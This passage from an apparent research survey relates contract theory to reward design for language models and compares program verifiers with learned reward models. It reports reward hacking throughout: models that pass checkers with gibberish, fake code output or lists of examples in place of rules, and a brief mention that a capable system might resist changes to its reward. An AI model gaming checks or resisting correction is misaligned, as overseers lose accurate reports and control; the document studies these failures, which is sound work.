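Sellers can be just as exposed to small errors. In an example from Carroll's survey, a buyer's value is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the seller posts the best price, 2, which earns 4/3 on average. If the middle value is really 1.99, a buyer with that value won't buy, and the seller's average revenue halves to 2/3.

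Madarász and Prat (2017) studied sellers in this position, including those who offer a long menu of goods and prices. They found that the seller can keep the menu and limit the loss from errors in the model by giving the buyer back a small fraction of the profit on each sale. If the model is off by ε, the fraction should be of the order of √ε, and the largest possible loss is then of the same order.

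The square root comes from a trade-off between two losses. An error of size ε can make the wrong item on the menu look better to the buyer by roughly ε. If the buyer gets back a fraction δ of the profit, switching to an item that earns the seller D less also costs the buyer δD, so the buyer switches only if D is less than about ε/δ. With profit measured in units of about 1, the seller loses up to ε/δ from switching and a further δ from the rebate. The total is smallest when δ is about √ε. To guard against an error of 1 per cent, the seller would therefore give back roughly 10 per cent of the profit.

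Carroll and Meng obtained the same result for contracts with hidden actions, and showed that no other method can make the loss shrink faster than √ε. When the designer's model is nearly right, though, adjusting the optimal rule can be better than replacing it. In the three-action example, the principal could leave the bonus at 3 and also give the agent 5 per cent of what is left. High effort would then pay the agent 0.675, moderate effort 0.625 and the shortcut 0.64, so the agent would choose high effort and the principal would keep 3.33, more than any linear contract earns. But this repair would fail if the shortcut reached the top outcome a quarter of the time, while the half share would still work.

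The designer can also avoid probabilities altogether. A seller who believes that values are uniform between 0 and 1 will post a price of 1/2. If values actually run from 0 to 0.4, the seller never makes a sale. The previous section's rule of charging what one earlier buyer was willing to pay still earns two-thirds of the optimum, because the seller doesn't need to know the range. The rule does require the earlier buyer to come from the same population as the next one.

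A seller of several items also has to know how the buyer's values for them are related. The lottery menu in the previous section did slightly better than separate prices when the buyer's values for the two items were independent. If the two values are always both high or both low, the same menu earns only 2, while separate prices still earn 2.5. Carroll proved in 2017 that when a seller knows the distribution of values for each item but nothing about how they are related, selling each item separately guarantees the most revenue.

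However, robust pricing is not always simple. Bergemann and Schlag considered a seller who knows only that the buyer's value lies between 0 and 1. The worst-case revenue is zero at any price, since the buyer may value the item at nothing, so they measured regret instead. Regret is how much less the seller earns than a seller who knew the buyer's value would. The best fixed price is 1/2, and it can leave a regret of 1/2 if the buyer's value is either just below the price or equal to 1.

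The seller does better with a random price between 0.37 and 1, drawn with density 1/p at each price p. A buyer with value v in that range then pays v − 0.37 on average, so the regret is always 0.37. A buyer with a lower value never buys, but the regret is then below 0.37. In this case, buyers might well find the robust rule harder to understand and trust than a posted price.

### Learning the contract by trial and error

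A principal who does not know the right contract can try several and learn from the outcomes. Zhu, Bates and colleagues studied this problem in 2023, and the 2026 survey by Dütting and colleagues summarizes their results. In each of S rounds, the principal posts a contract, an agent from an unknown population responds, and the principal sees only the outcome. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1. Regret is the principal's total loss compared with using the best single contract of the same type in every round.

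With linear contracts, the best learning methods have regret of order S^(2/3) over S rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks in proportion to 1/S^(1/3). With general contracts, which set a separate payment for each of m outcomes, no method can guarantee regret of a lower order than S^(1 − 1/(m+2)). For ten outcomes the exponent is 11/12, and an exponent of 1 would mean losing a constant amount every round. Ignoring constant factors, reducing the average loss to 0.01 takes about a million rounds with linear contracts and at least 10^24 with general contracts over ten outcomes.

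Linear contracts are easier to learn because a principal who pays slightly too much loses little. In the three-action example, a share of 0.51 earns 2.94, close to the best possible 3. A share of 0.49 earns only 2.04, because the agent drops to moderate effort. A principal can therefore try 100 shares spaced 0.01 apart, knowing that one of them earns within about 0.01 a round of the best. Over a million rounds, finding a good share among the 100 loses the principal roughly another 0.01 a round.

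A general contract with ten payments, each set at one of 100 levels, has 10^20 possible combinations. Raising the payments isn't reliably safe. Some small changes to any general contract do little harm, but they lie in a narrow range of directions that the principal would have to find.

The comparison is less one-sided than it looks. It measures each type of contract only against the best of that type, so a principal who quickly learns the best share may still do much worse than they would with the best general contract. The bad result for general contracts also depends on cases where the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, and other researchers have found faster methods for agents with few actions.

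### Is the worst case the right test?

Critics object that considering only the worst case is too pessimistic, and hardly anyone makes decisions that way. In the three-action example, raising the share from 0.5 to 0.577 improves the guarantee by 0.07 but lowers the principal's payoff by 0.46 if the model is right. Carroll replies that hardly anyone has a complete set of probabilities either. Real decisions fall between these two extremes, where they are hard to model, and both extremes can be useful simplifications.

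The objection is stronger if the principal can estimate how likely the shortcut is. Suppose the principal thinks the 20 per cent shortcut exists with probability q. The original bonus earns 3.5 − 2.7q on average and the half share earns 3, so the half share is better once q exceeds about 18.5 per cent. But a principal who can describe the shortcut well enough to calculate this can do better than either by raising the bonus from 3 to 3.16. This makes high effort slightly more attractive than the shortcut and earns 3.37 whether or not the shortcut exists. The case for the half share therefore depends on shortcuts that the principal cannot list in advance.

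The answer also depends on what the principal doesn't know. The quarter share guarantees 3 if the principal is unsure only of the probabilities, but it guarantees nothing if the principal is unsure of the list of actions. Carroll's survey describes other kinds of ignorance that lead to different simple rules. In a 1978 model by Hurwicz and Shapiro, the agent's cost rises with the square of effort at an unknown rate. Paying the agent half of the output guarantees the principal the largest fraction of what a fully informed principal would earn. Frankel considered a school that doesn't know how generously a teacher likes to grade. The school gets its best guarantee by telling the teacher how many of each grade to give. In Garrett's model, a government buying from a supplier gets its best guarantee by offering a choice between a low fixed price and full repayment of costs.

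Carroll cautions against concluding from such results that robust rules are generally simple. Lawyers, for example, often make software licences and phone contracts robust by listing every contingency they can think of. Economists also find it easier to publish models with simple answers, so the number of theorems in which a simple rule is best is weak evidence of how often simple rules are best in general.

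## Does the economic argument carry over to training a model?

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) matches the parts of a contract to the parts of a language model's training roughly as follows.

| Contract theory | Training a language model |
|---|---|
| Principal | Whoever supplies the reward, usually the developer |
| Agent | The model |
| Action | A set of probabilities over possible answers |
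| Outcome | The answer the model writes |
| Contract | The reward specification |
| Payment | The score |
| Cost of the action | The KL penalty |
| Limits on payments | A lowest and a highest possible score |

The match between the economists' hidden-action model and AI training is weakest for outcomes. In the hidden-action model, the principal can't see what the agent did but knows what the result is worth. A developer may not know what an answer is worth even after reading all of it.

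### What has no counterpart in training

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson describes an agent as someone you pay to assist you. A training reward is not a payment in this sense, because a reward of 1,000 costs the developer no more than a reward of 1.

This removes the main tension in contract design. In the four-action example, the principal kept at most 1 whatever share of the outcome it offered, but 3.7 under the best contract. If payments were free, the principal could hand over the whole outcome. The agent would then choose the best action, and the principal would still count its full value of 1,000, so the simplest possible contract would be as good as the optimal one. A developer therefore can't use the approximation ratios for contracts, or those for auctions, which compare revenue, to work out how much a simple reward loses.

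A model also can't opt out of training. The auction with side bets failed because the bidders stayed away, but a developer doesn't have to persuade a model to take part and only needs some answers to score higher than others.

Economists usually assume that the agent knows all its options and picks the best one. Training instead makes an answer more probable after the model has happened to write it. Suppose a model would find a shortcut once in a million answers, and a training run collects eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts. The chance that the shortcut turns up at all is about 8 per cent. A model can miss an excellent answer for the same reason.

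The best reward for training depends on how the model behaves beforehand. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and no single reward model was best for all of them. They also proved that a reward for one particular good answer can work quickly on a model that sometimes writes that answer, but take arbitrarily long on a model that almost never does. If a developer instead skips training and keeps the highest-scoring of several answers, a perfectly accurate reward is always best.

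*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on long-lived personal assistants, treats an agent's responsiveness to incentives as something to measure. It does not assume a best response, because a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it.

The economic model fits better when an AI agent works under an actual contract. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the agent decides which language model to use and how much effort to spend on a task, and the principal offers it a share of the result. The researchers first trained the agent to respond as well as it could. The principal then tried 21 possible shares over 3,000 rounds of maths problems and settled on one close to the theoretical best.

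### A guarantee about the score

If payments are free, a developer who could score the true value of every answer would have little reason to use any other reward, but nobody can observe the true value of most answers. The KL penalty complicates this argument, as the last part of this section explains.

Carroll's guarantee for linear contracts excludes that difficulty by assuming that the agent receives a share of the value actually produced. Suppose instead that a contract pays the agent a quarter of recorded sales, and customers later cancel most of the orders. If recorded sales of 4,000 bring in only 500, the principal still pays the agent 1,000 and loses 500.

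A version of the guarantee holds for training. Training maximises the average score minus the KL penalty, which is zero for the starting model. If the starting model's average score is S and training finds the maximum, the trained model's average score minus its penalty is at least S. The penalty is never negative, so the average score itself is also at least S. Like Carroll's proof, this argument doesn't require a list of what the agent might do.

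However, the guarantee protects only the score. If the score can overstate an answer's value by as much as e, the average true value may be as low as S − e. Training also tends to favour the answers that the score overstates most. The guarantee applies equally to a learned reward model with billions of parameters and a ten-line program, so it gives no reason to prefer the program unless the program measures value more accurately.

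Two pieces of advice about contracts also apply to training. Developers should tie the reward to the outcome they want where they can measure it, and they should expect behaviour they didn't plan for. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system learned to score highly by circling around the targets without finishing the race. A reward for finishing position would have made circling worthless, even though nobody had anticipated that behaviour.

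### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such failures are normal. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation, and people can rarely write one. A buyer who promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday has not said what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop, or if the peas arrive rotten.

Contracts have gaps because the people who write them can't foresee everything, because working out further cases takes time and money, and because courts can't verify some of the things that matter. Reward designers face the first two limits as well, and instead of the third they face learning problems that no known method solves. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and want researchers to look for the best incomplete reward.

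People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose, when they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate or let a court decide. A developer can likewise plan to revise a reward after seeing how the model responds to it. This favours a short rule, because it is easier to see which part to change. Revising a reward should also be easier than revising a business contract, where one side often has to pay the other to accept new terms. However, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a very capable system might resist a change to its reward.

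One of the economists' remedies is to sell the firm to the agent. The agent pays a fixed sum and keeps everything the firm earns, so it benefits from running the firm well. The equivalent in AI would be to give the model the complete human utility function, which nobody can write down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a partial version. A system that tags photos for a social network might also be rewarded for the network's size and advertising revenue, and penalized for bad publicity. When Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas, the error probably made all of these measures worse. This reward would be closer to what the company wants, but it would be much harder to audit. The measures respond slowly and to many things at once, so a developer could rarely trace a change in them to a particular tag.

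Their main proposal comes from law. Suppose a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. If the reward counts only boxes, the robot will knock the vase over. A human worker paid by the box would walk around it, because every contract comes with implied terms. Courts, employers and neighbours penalise people who break things, and most people would feel guilty anyway.

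Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want systems that can predict what a community would condemn in a given situation and count it as a loss. They don't want designers to build in a fixed list of such norms, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract. A general rule against disturbing the surroundings would also fail, because the boxes might hold equipment that injured people urgently need, or the vase might be sacred to them.

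Today's language models are trained on a lot of text about vases and blame, so they start with much of the knowledge that the robot lacked. But a reward that counts only boxes gives a model no credit for using that knowledge, and training will gradually remove careful habits that slow the work down. A KL penalty partly protects those habits, because it penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point.

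Written rules also leave room for interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers an ambiguous rule that could be read as permitting a model to protect humanity at the expense of individual users. To find such rules, the researchers prompt a judge model with 12 different strategies of interpretation and measure how much its verdicts disagree. They then try to reduce the disagreement by rewriting the rule, as a government agency might, or by telling the judge how to interpret it. A developer could run the same test on a one-sentence reward before training on it, because a short rule isn't simple in practice if reasonable readers apply it differently.

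### The best reward under a KL penalty

Even a developer who knew exactly what the user wanted might do better with a different reward. Wang and colleagues study this as a Stackelberg game, in which one party commits to a move and the other responds. The developer chooses a reward to maximise the user's average utility, and the model responds with the policy that maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty.

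In their example, a model answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent of the time. The user values the replies at 1 and 2, and β, the weight of the penalty, is 1. By the formula in the first section, a model trained on the user's own values gives the neutral reply 23 per cent of the time, and the user's average utility is 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3 instead, the model gives the neutral reply 69 per cent of the time, and the user's average utility is 1.69.

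As with the pass-or-fail reward in the first section, the advantage comes from the reward's scale, and cutting β to a third would have the same effect. The KL divergence from the starting model rises from 0.07 to 1.00. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) includes a proof that training with a KL penalty gives the best policy for the chosen reward among all policies no further from the starting model. So in this example, no reward could have raised the user's utility above 1.23 without moving the model further.

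To keep the model from moving too far, Wang and colleagues require every reward to lie between 0 and a cap B. They prove that the best reward within these limits is a threshold, which gives B to every answer worth more to the user than some cut-off and 0 to every answer worth less. The cut-off equals the average utility the model delivers after training on that same reward.

The proof rests on a short formula. If the reward for one answer rises slightly, the user's average utility changes at the rate

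(1/β) × p × (u − U)

where p is the answer's current probability, u is its value to the user and U is the current average. Raising the reward of an answer that is better than average always helps, and so does lowering the reward of one that is worse. Every reward therefore ends up at one of the two limits, except for answers worth exactly the average. A computer can find the cut-off by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie.

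Suppose three answers are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the user, the model initially writes them 5, 25 and 70 per cent of the time, β is 1 and the cap is 2.

| Rewards for the three answers | User's average utility | KL divergence from start |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.35 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 0 (only the best answer) | 1.75 | 0.28 |
| 2, 1, 0 (the user's values minus 1) | 1.81 | 0.25 |
| 2, 2, 0 (threshold) | 1.89 | 0.45 |
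| 2.58, 1.29, 0 (the same values, stretched beyond the cap) | 1.98 | 0.45 |

Subtracting 1 from every reward changes nothing, so the third row is the result of training on the user's own values. The threshold does better because the second-best answer is already fairly common, and a full reward makes it much more common. But in the last row, the user's values do better still with the same KL divergence. The threshold is therefore the best reward if the developer has to limit the range of scores at a given β, but the user's own values, suitably scaled, are best if the developer mainly cares about how far the model moves.

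Lambert reports that most systems trained on human feedback still used a KL penalty in 2026, but the analysis does not cover reasoning models trained without one.

### How well the threshold works in practice

The theorem also assumes that the user's utility is known, but in practice it comes from a learned reward model. Suppose that model is wrong about the second answer, which is really worth 0. The threshold then lowers the true average from 0.85 to 0.62, while the graded reward of 2, 1 and 0 raises it to 1.03. If the model is wrong about the top answer instead, the threshold does better than the graded reward. Small errors don't affect an all-or-nothing reward unless they cross the cut-off, in which case the reward magnifies them.

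Wang and colleagues tested their reward at inference time, using scores to influence each next word as the model wrote, and did not train any language models on it. In six comparisons on two open models with 8 billion parameters each, the new reward raised the average score by 0.10 to 0.32 over the raw scores. GPT-4 judged answers produced with the new reward at least as good as those from raw scores in 59 to 75 per cent of comparisons. Those figures count ties as successes, so 50 per cent would not mean that the two were equal.

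In most of these tests, the reward model that steered the answers also graded them. When a different reward model did the grading, answers steered by the new reward still scored higher, though in one case only slightly (−4.52 against −4.58). Those two reward models disagreed on 40 per cent of answer pairs.

The reward they tested was also not quite the one in the theorem, which is optimal on paper but needed some adjustment before it worked well. They replaced the sudden jump at the cut-off with a smooth curve, because with a jump, a tiny difference between two answers could decide whether each got the full reward or none. With a large cap, making the curve steeper helped at first but then lowered the average score. They also limited one factor in the calculation to 2 for numerical stability, which made the cut-off lower than the theorem requires. In theory, that factor could exceed a thousand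 at the caps they allowed.

The optimal rule in this case is simple, with only two possible rewards and a single cut-off. But the cut-off is different for every prompt, because it depends on how often the starting model writes each possible answer and how much the user values that answer. Wang and colleagues estimated the cut-off from ten candidates at a time, and one of their two methods recalculated it for every word. To check a score, an outsider would need the starting model, the reward model and a record of the candidates.

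This complication disappears when every answer is either right or wrong. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the average lies between them as long as the model sometimes writes each kind. The best capped reward then gives B to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, whatever the prompt and the starting model. For maths problems, a program that checks answers correctly is therefore a simple rule that is also optimal.

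## When do rule-based checks beat learned reward models?

Programs that check answers make mistakes. They sometimes reject correct outputs (false negatives), such as "180 minutes" when the answer key has "3 hours", and sometimes accept wrong ones (false positives). Learned reward models make both kinds of error too. Whether a rule-based check or a learned model gives the better reward depends less on how many errors each makes than on whether the model being trained can learn to exploit them.

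### Why developers turned to programs

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the best-known case for program checks. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, with two equally weighted rewards. One was for correct results, which a program checked, in tasks such as maths and coding, and the other was for putting the reasoning between required markers. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

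DeepSeek said it did not use learned reward models on these tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large training runs, retraining them takes a lot of computing power, and they complicate the whole process.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, since nothing in the program checks discouraged this. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance slightly. DeepSeek also used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

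### Too much training on a learned score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a learned reward fails when language models are optimised for it. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the large model's labels for 90,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised language models for the smaller models' scores and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

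The true score rose at first, then peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in true score closely followed one of two formulas:

d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning

d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n

Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n answers instead of training the language model. The numbers a and b depend on the reward model, and a large b means its score soon becomes misleading.

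If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gain under the best-of-n formula peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking from about 150 answers. The gain falls to 0.75 when d is 3, or about 22,000 answers, and to zero when d is 4. It declines more slowly in reinforcement learning, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak instead of twice. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

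Larger reward models and more data improved the true score. A KL penalty did not improve it at any given distance from the starting model, and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

Later work found diminishing returns from extra data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the highest true score that best-of-n could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, over a range from 600 to 300,000. If this pattern continued, repeating the gain from that 500-fold increase would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. With a plain logarithm, which fits the data almost as well, it would take 150 million.

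A judge can fail even when it has the correct answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on school maths problems, with a somewhat larger model as the judge. The judge had the answer key, but the true reward still collapsed. The collapse coincided with a rise in the gradient, which measures how steeply the score changes as the model's parameters change. Penalising large gradients prevented the collapse, and it outperformed a KL penalty in a range of experiments. Ackermann and colleagues do not show that this method helps when the judge overrates a broad range of similar answers, where the score would be high but not steep.

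### A more accurate checker can be a worse reward

Maths allows a direct comparison, because a program and a language model can both check answers against the same key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used checking programs on four maths datasets. More than 99 per cent of the answers the programs accepted were correct. But the programs accepted only 86 per cent of correct answers on average, and 78 per cent on the hardest dataset, because they often failed to recognise answers in an unexpected form. They missed a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

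Huang and colleagues then had a language model recheck every answer that the program rejected. With a small, general-purpose model doing the rechecking, the average score of the model in training on six maths benchmarks rose from 41.0 per cent to 57.3 per cent, compared with 55.0 per cent when the program checked answers alone.

Training the small model specifically to check answers made it more accurate on a fixed set of examples but worse as a reward. After about 450 steps, the training score jumped, but grades from GPT-4o, used as an independent check, did not rise with it and later fell steeply. The model being trained with this reward had learned to output a single opening bracket or a long stretch of gibberish, which the checker accepted.

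The table compares three of the checkers. The first two columns of figures cover only answers that the program rejected. The third shows how often each checker accepted a wrong answer with a misleading opening, such as a claim that the answer is known to be correct.

| Second checker | Share of accepted answers that were correct | Share of correct answers accepted | Misleading openings accepted | In training |
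|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% | 49% | 21.7% | No hacking seen |
| Same model, trained to check | 73% | 62% | 35.0% | Hacked after about 450 steps |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 90% | 78% | 0.2% | No hacking seen |

A checker's accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to its safety in training. The test set contains answers that models wrote before training, but training keeps reinforcing whatever the checker accepts, including answers that would almost never appear in the test set.

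xVerify was both the most accurate of the three and the hardest to exploit. It gives only a verdict, while the other two write out their reasoning first, which may give a misleading answer more chance to influence the result. Size does not seem to explain the difference, because a version of xVerify with half a billion parameters was about as resistant. The general model's clean record in training may not last, since it accepted empty symbols as answers 23.6 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was simply too weak to find this out.

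### How many errors can training tolerate?

The Youden index, which dates from 1950, combines both kinds of error into one number:

J = share of correct outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that ignores the output has a J of 0. A program that accepts 86 per cent of correct answers and 1 per cent of wrong ones has a J of 0.85. A more lenient judge that accepts 95 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones has a J of 0.75.

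Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 20 attempts. Out of 1,000 answers, the lenient judge accepts about 48 of the 50 correct ones and 190 of the 950 wrong ones, so four-fifths of the rewards go to wrong answers. Training can still work because it compares each answer with the group's average, which is about 0.24. A correct answer earns 0.95 on average, well above that, and a wrong one earns 0.20, slightly below it.

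Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this reasoning into a theory of how training proceeds. If p is the share of wrong answers, it changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Everything here except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. When J is above 0, wrong answers gradually disappear. When it is below 0, they take over, and at exactly 0 training has no direction. Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python code, using a verifier with artificial errors. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the theory predicts.

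In this theory, errors slow training without changing where it ends. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. By their formula, if both kinds of error are equally common at that J, training runs at half of full speed when half of the answers are wrong, and at a third when only a tenth are wrong. The theory also assumes that the model sometimes writes a correct answer.

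Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much error training could tolerate. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on short Python problems, each with three tests. They reversed every test result for randomly selected groups of answers, making a new selection each time a problem came up. With 20 per cent of groups reversed, the final score was within 1 point of the 89.0 reached with correct results. It was about 2 points below that baseline at 30 per cent and substantially lower at 40 per cent. The validation set had only 90 problems and each setting had few runs, so the true loss at 20 per cent could be nearly 3 points.

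A reversed group pushes the model in the opposite direction. With 20 per cent of groups reversed, there are four correct pushes for every wrong one, which leaves 60 per cent of the original push on average. J is also 60 per cent, since the verifier accepts 80 per cent of correct results and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Reversing results for individual answers seemed to do more harm than reversing whole groups. With 10 per cent reversed, the final score was 86.3 for individual answers and 88.3 for whole groups.

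These errors largely cancel out because no particular answer benefits from them for long, but real verifiers tend to repeat their errors. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 90.0 with real tests, 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The smaller judge's score kept rising after the real results began to fall. Both judges recognised more than 90 per cent of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. Each result comes from a single run.

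### Errors that recur

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how repeated verifier errors affect training on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect verifier, with which accuracy rose from about 20 to 90 per cent, and then added one flaw at a time.

Even extreme, repeated false negatives only delayed training. One verifier rejected every answer in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to insert repetitive words that kept the language detector from recognizing English. Both then got better at arithmetic. So a model can learn even if the verifier rejects most correct answers, as long as it accepts some way of writing them, though the model may pick up odd habits. If the verifier rejected every answer to a certain kind of question, the model would learn nothing from those questions.

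Repeated false positives did more lasting damage. One verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct one. Within about 50 steps, nearly all the model's wrong answers passed, so rewards differed too little for the model to learn much from them, and accuracy stopped improving. Results were worse when the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. Training probably pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

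Other verifiers accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When that word was "Certainly", the model started its answers with it and mostly reasoned correctly, but its accuracy levelled off too early. Accuracy fell almost to zero when the word was "python", and the model wrote what looked like Python code and then made up the output.

The Youden index (J) does not predict this collapse. Suppose a model works through a sum in plain steps 90 per cent of the time and gets 20 per cent of those answers right. Otherwise, it writes Python code and makes up the output, which is right 2 per cent of the time. The verifier accepts every correct answer and every answer that contains "python". At first it accepts 12 per cent of wrong answers, so J is 0.88. But plain answers earn an average reward of 0.2 and code answers earn 1, so training favours code. If the model switches to code completely,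 its accuracy falls from 18 to 2 per cent. J never drops below 0, because the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Rad and colleagues' theory does not account for this failure because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass.

Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depends mainly on how often the starting model already produces the pattern that the verifier wrongly rewards, and on whether answers with that pattern are better or worse than average by the true standard. Patterns that go with bad answers cause a collapse if they are common, but tend to disappear if they are rare. Patterns that go with good answers cause a plateau. A developer could measure both factors on the starting model, but only after guessing which pattern to look for.

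A verifier's errors may also do more harm when many problems share the same one. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny language model, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, so its error rate on fixed data was always the same. In the starting model, about 13 per cent of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training cut this figure to 2.5 per cent. When all the problems shared one wrong answer, the figure after training averaged 16 per cent and varied widely between runs.

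The same parameters produce the answers to every problem, so when one problem's check rejects an answer, that answer also becomes less likely on other problems. If the checks for every problem accept the same wrong answer, training does not make it less likely. Li and colleagues also compared two ways of repairing a verifier, each of which removed the same number of errors. Removing the error shared across problems led to accuracy 8 points higher than removing scattered errors, or 38 points higher with a larger learning rate. They suggest that the difference between shared and scattered errors could explain why some studies find verifier errors harmless and others do not, but they have not tested this on full-sized language models.

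### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

Large models also exploit program checks. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car", and write it in a logic language. A program then checks whether the rule gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle.

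A list of the eastbound trains passes this check without stating any general rule. Some models wrote such a list. Others disguised the list as a rule that named individual cars, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1."

To detect these shortcuts, Helff and colleagues also tested each answer on a copy of the puzzle with all the trains and cars renamed. A real rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list of the old names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second.

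| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 |
| OLMo-3 7B and 32B | 0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral-3 models | 0 |

Shortcuts were most common on hard puzzles. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, GPT-5 nano found a real rule for 3 per cent and took a shortcut on 74 per cent.

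Helff and colleagues link the shortcuts to training on program checks, which they presume OpenAI used for the GPT-5 reasoning models but not for GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. The table alone is weak evidence for this link because two OLMo-3 models with such training took no shortcuts, although OLMo-3.1, which had more of it, took 13.

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two identical 7-billion-parameter models on the puzzles, one with the original check and one with the renamed copy. When training used the original check, the scores from the two checks began to diverge after about 250 steps, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. There was almost no gap when training used the renamed copy. Anyone who read the original check could have noticed that it would accept a list, and the corrected check is hardly any longer.

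### Rising scores under uninformative rewards

A rise in test scores does not prove that the reward contained any information about correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that Qwen models could learn from incorrect rewards in maths. Zhu and Kang replied in 2026 that errors in the reward do hurt performance. Egashira and colleagues report that in Zhu and Kang's experiments, training collapsed completely when random answers replaced the answer key, and wrong answers from another language model reduced the gains.

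Some of the improvement may come from learning to format answers properly. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, an answer without a properly marked block of code lost a quarter of a point, even when the test results were reversed. Early answers often hit the length limit, so a model could raise its score just by finishing within the limit and marking its code. Plesner and colleagues could not fully separate this effect from better programming. A second training run with random verdicts would help a developer estimate how much improvement to expect from a reward unrelated to correctness.

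### Choosing between a program and a learned model

False positives are the greater danger because only they can raise the score above the true accuracy. If a verifier accepts at most 1 per cent of the trained model's wrong answers, the average score overstates accuracy by at most 1 percentage point, however long training lasts. A test on fixed data cannot establish this limit because training changes the model's answers. A developer can often establish it by reading the code if the verifier is a program that compares a number with an answer key, but not if it is a neural network.

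A program is a better reward than a learned model when code can compare the answers, the program accepts most of the correct ones, and the developer plans a long training run. The developer also has to make sure that passing the check requires the skill that training is meant to teach.

A learned model becomes more useful as the program rejects more correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that adding a language model as a second check improved results by 3.6 points on general science questions, where one program recognised only 47 per cent of correct answers, and by 2.3 points in maths. They recommend using the program first, then a model that gives only a verdict.

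Without an answer key or tests, a developer may have to use a learned score. Using the score only briefly, as DeepSeek did, or alternating it with a more reliable but more expensive check is then safer. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect verifier at every tenth step prevented most of the loss from a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step.

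## What can an audit show that the reward cannot?

A verifier gives the same reward to every answer it accepts, including false positives. A developer therefore can't tell from a rising average reward whether the model is learning to write correct answers or false positives. To find out, the developer needs an audit, which compares some of the verdicts with the truth using a source other than the verifier. A developer can audit the verifier before training by trying it on sample answers, or during training by checking some of the answers it accepts.

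### How false positives spread

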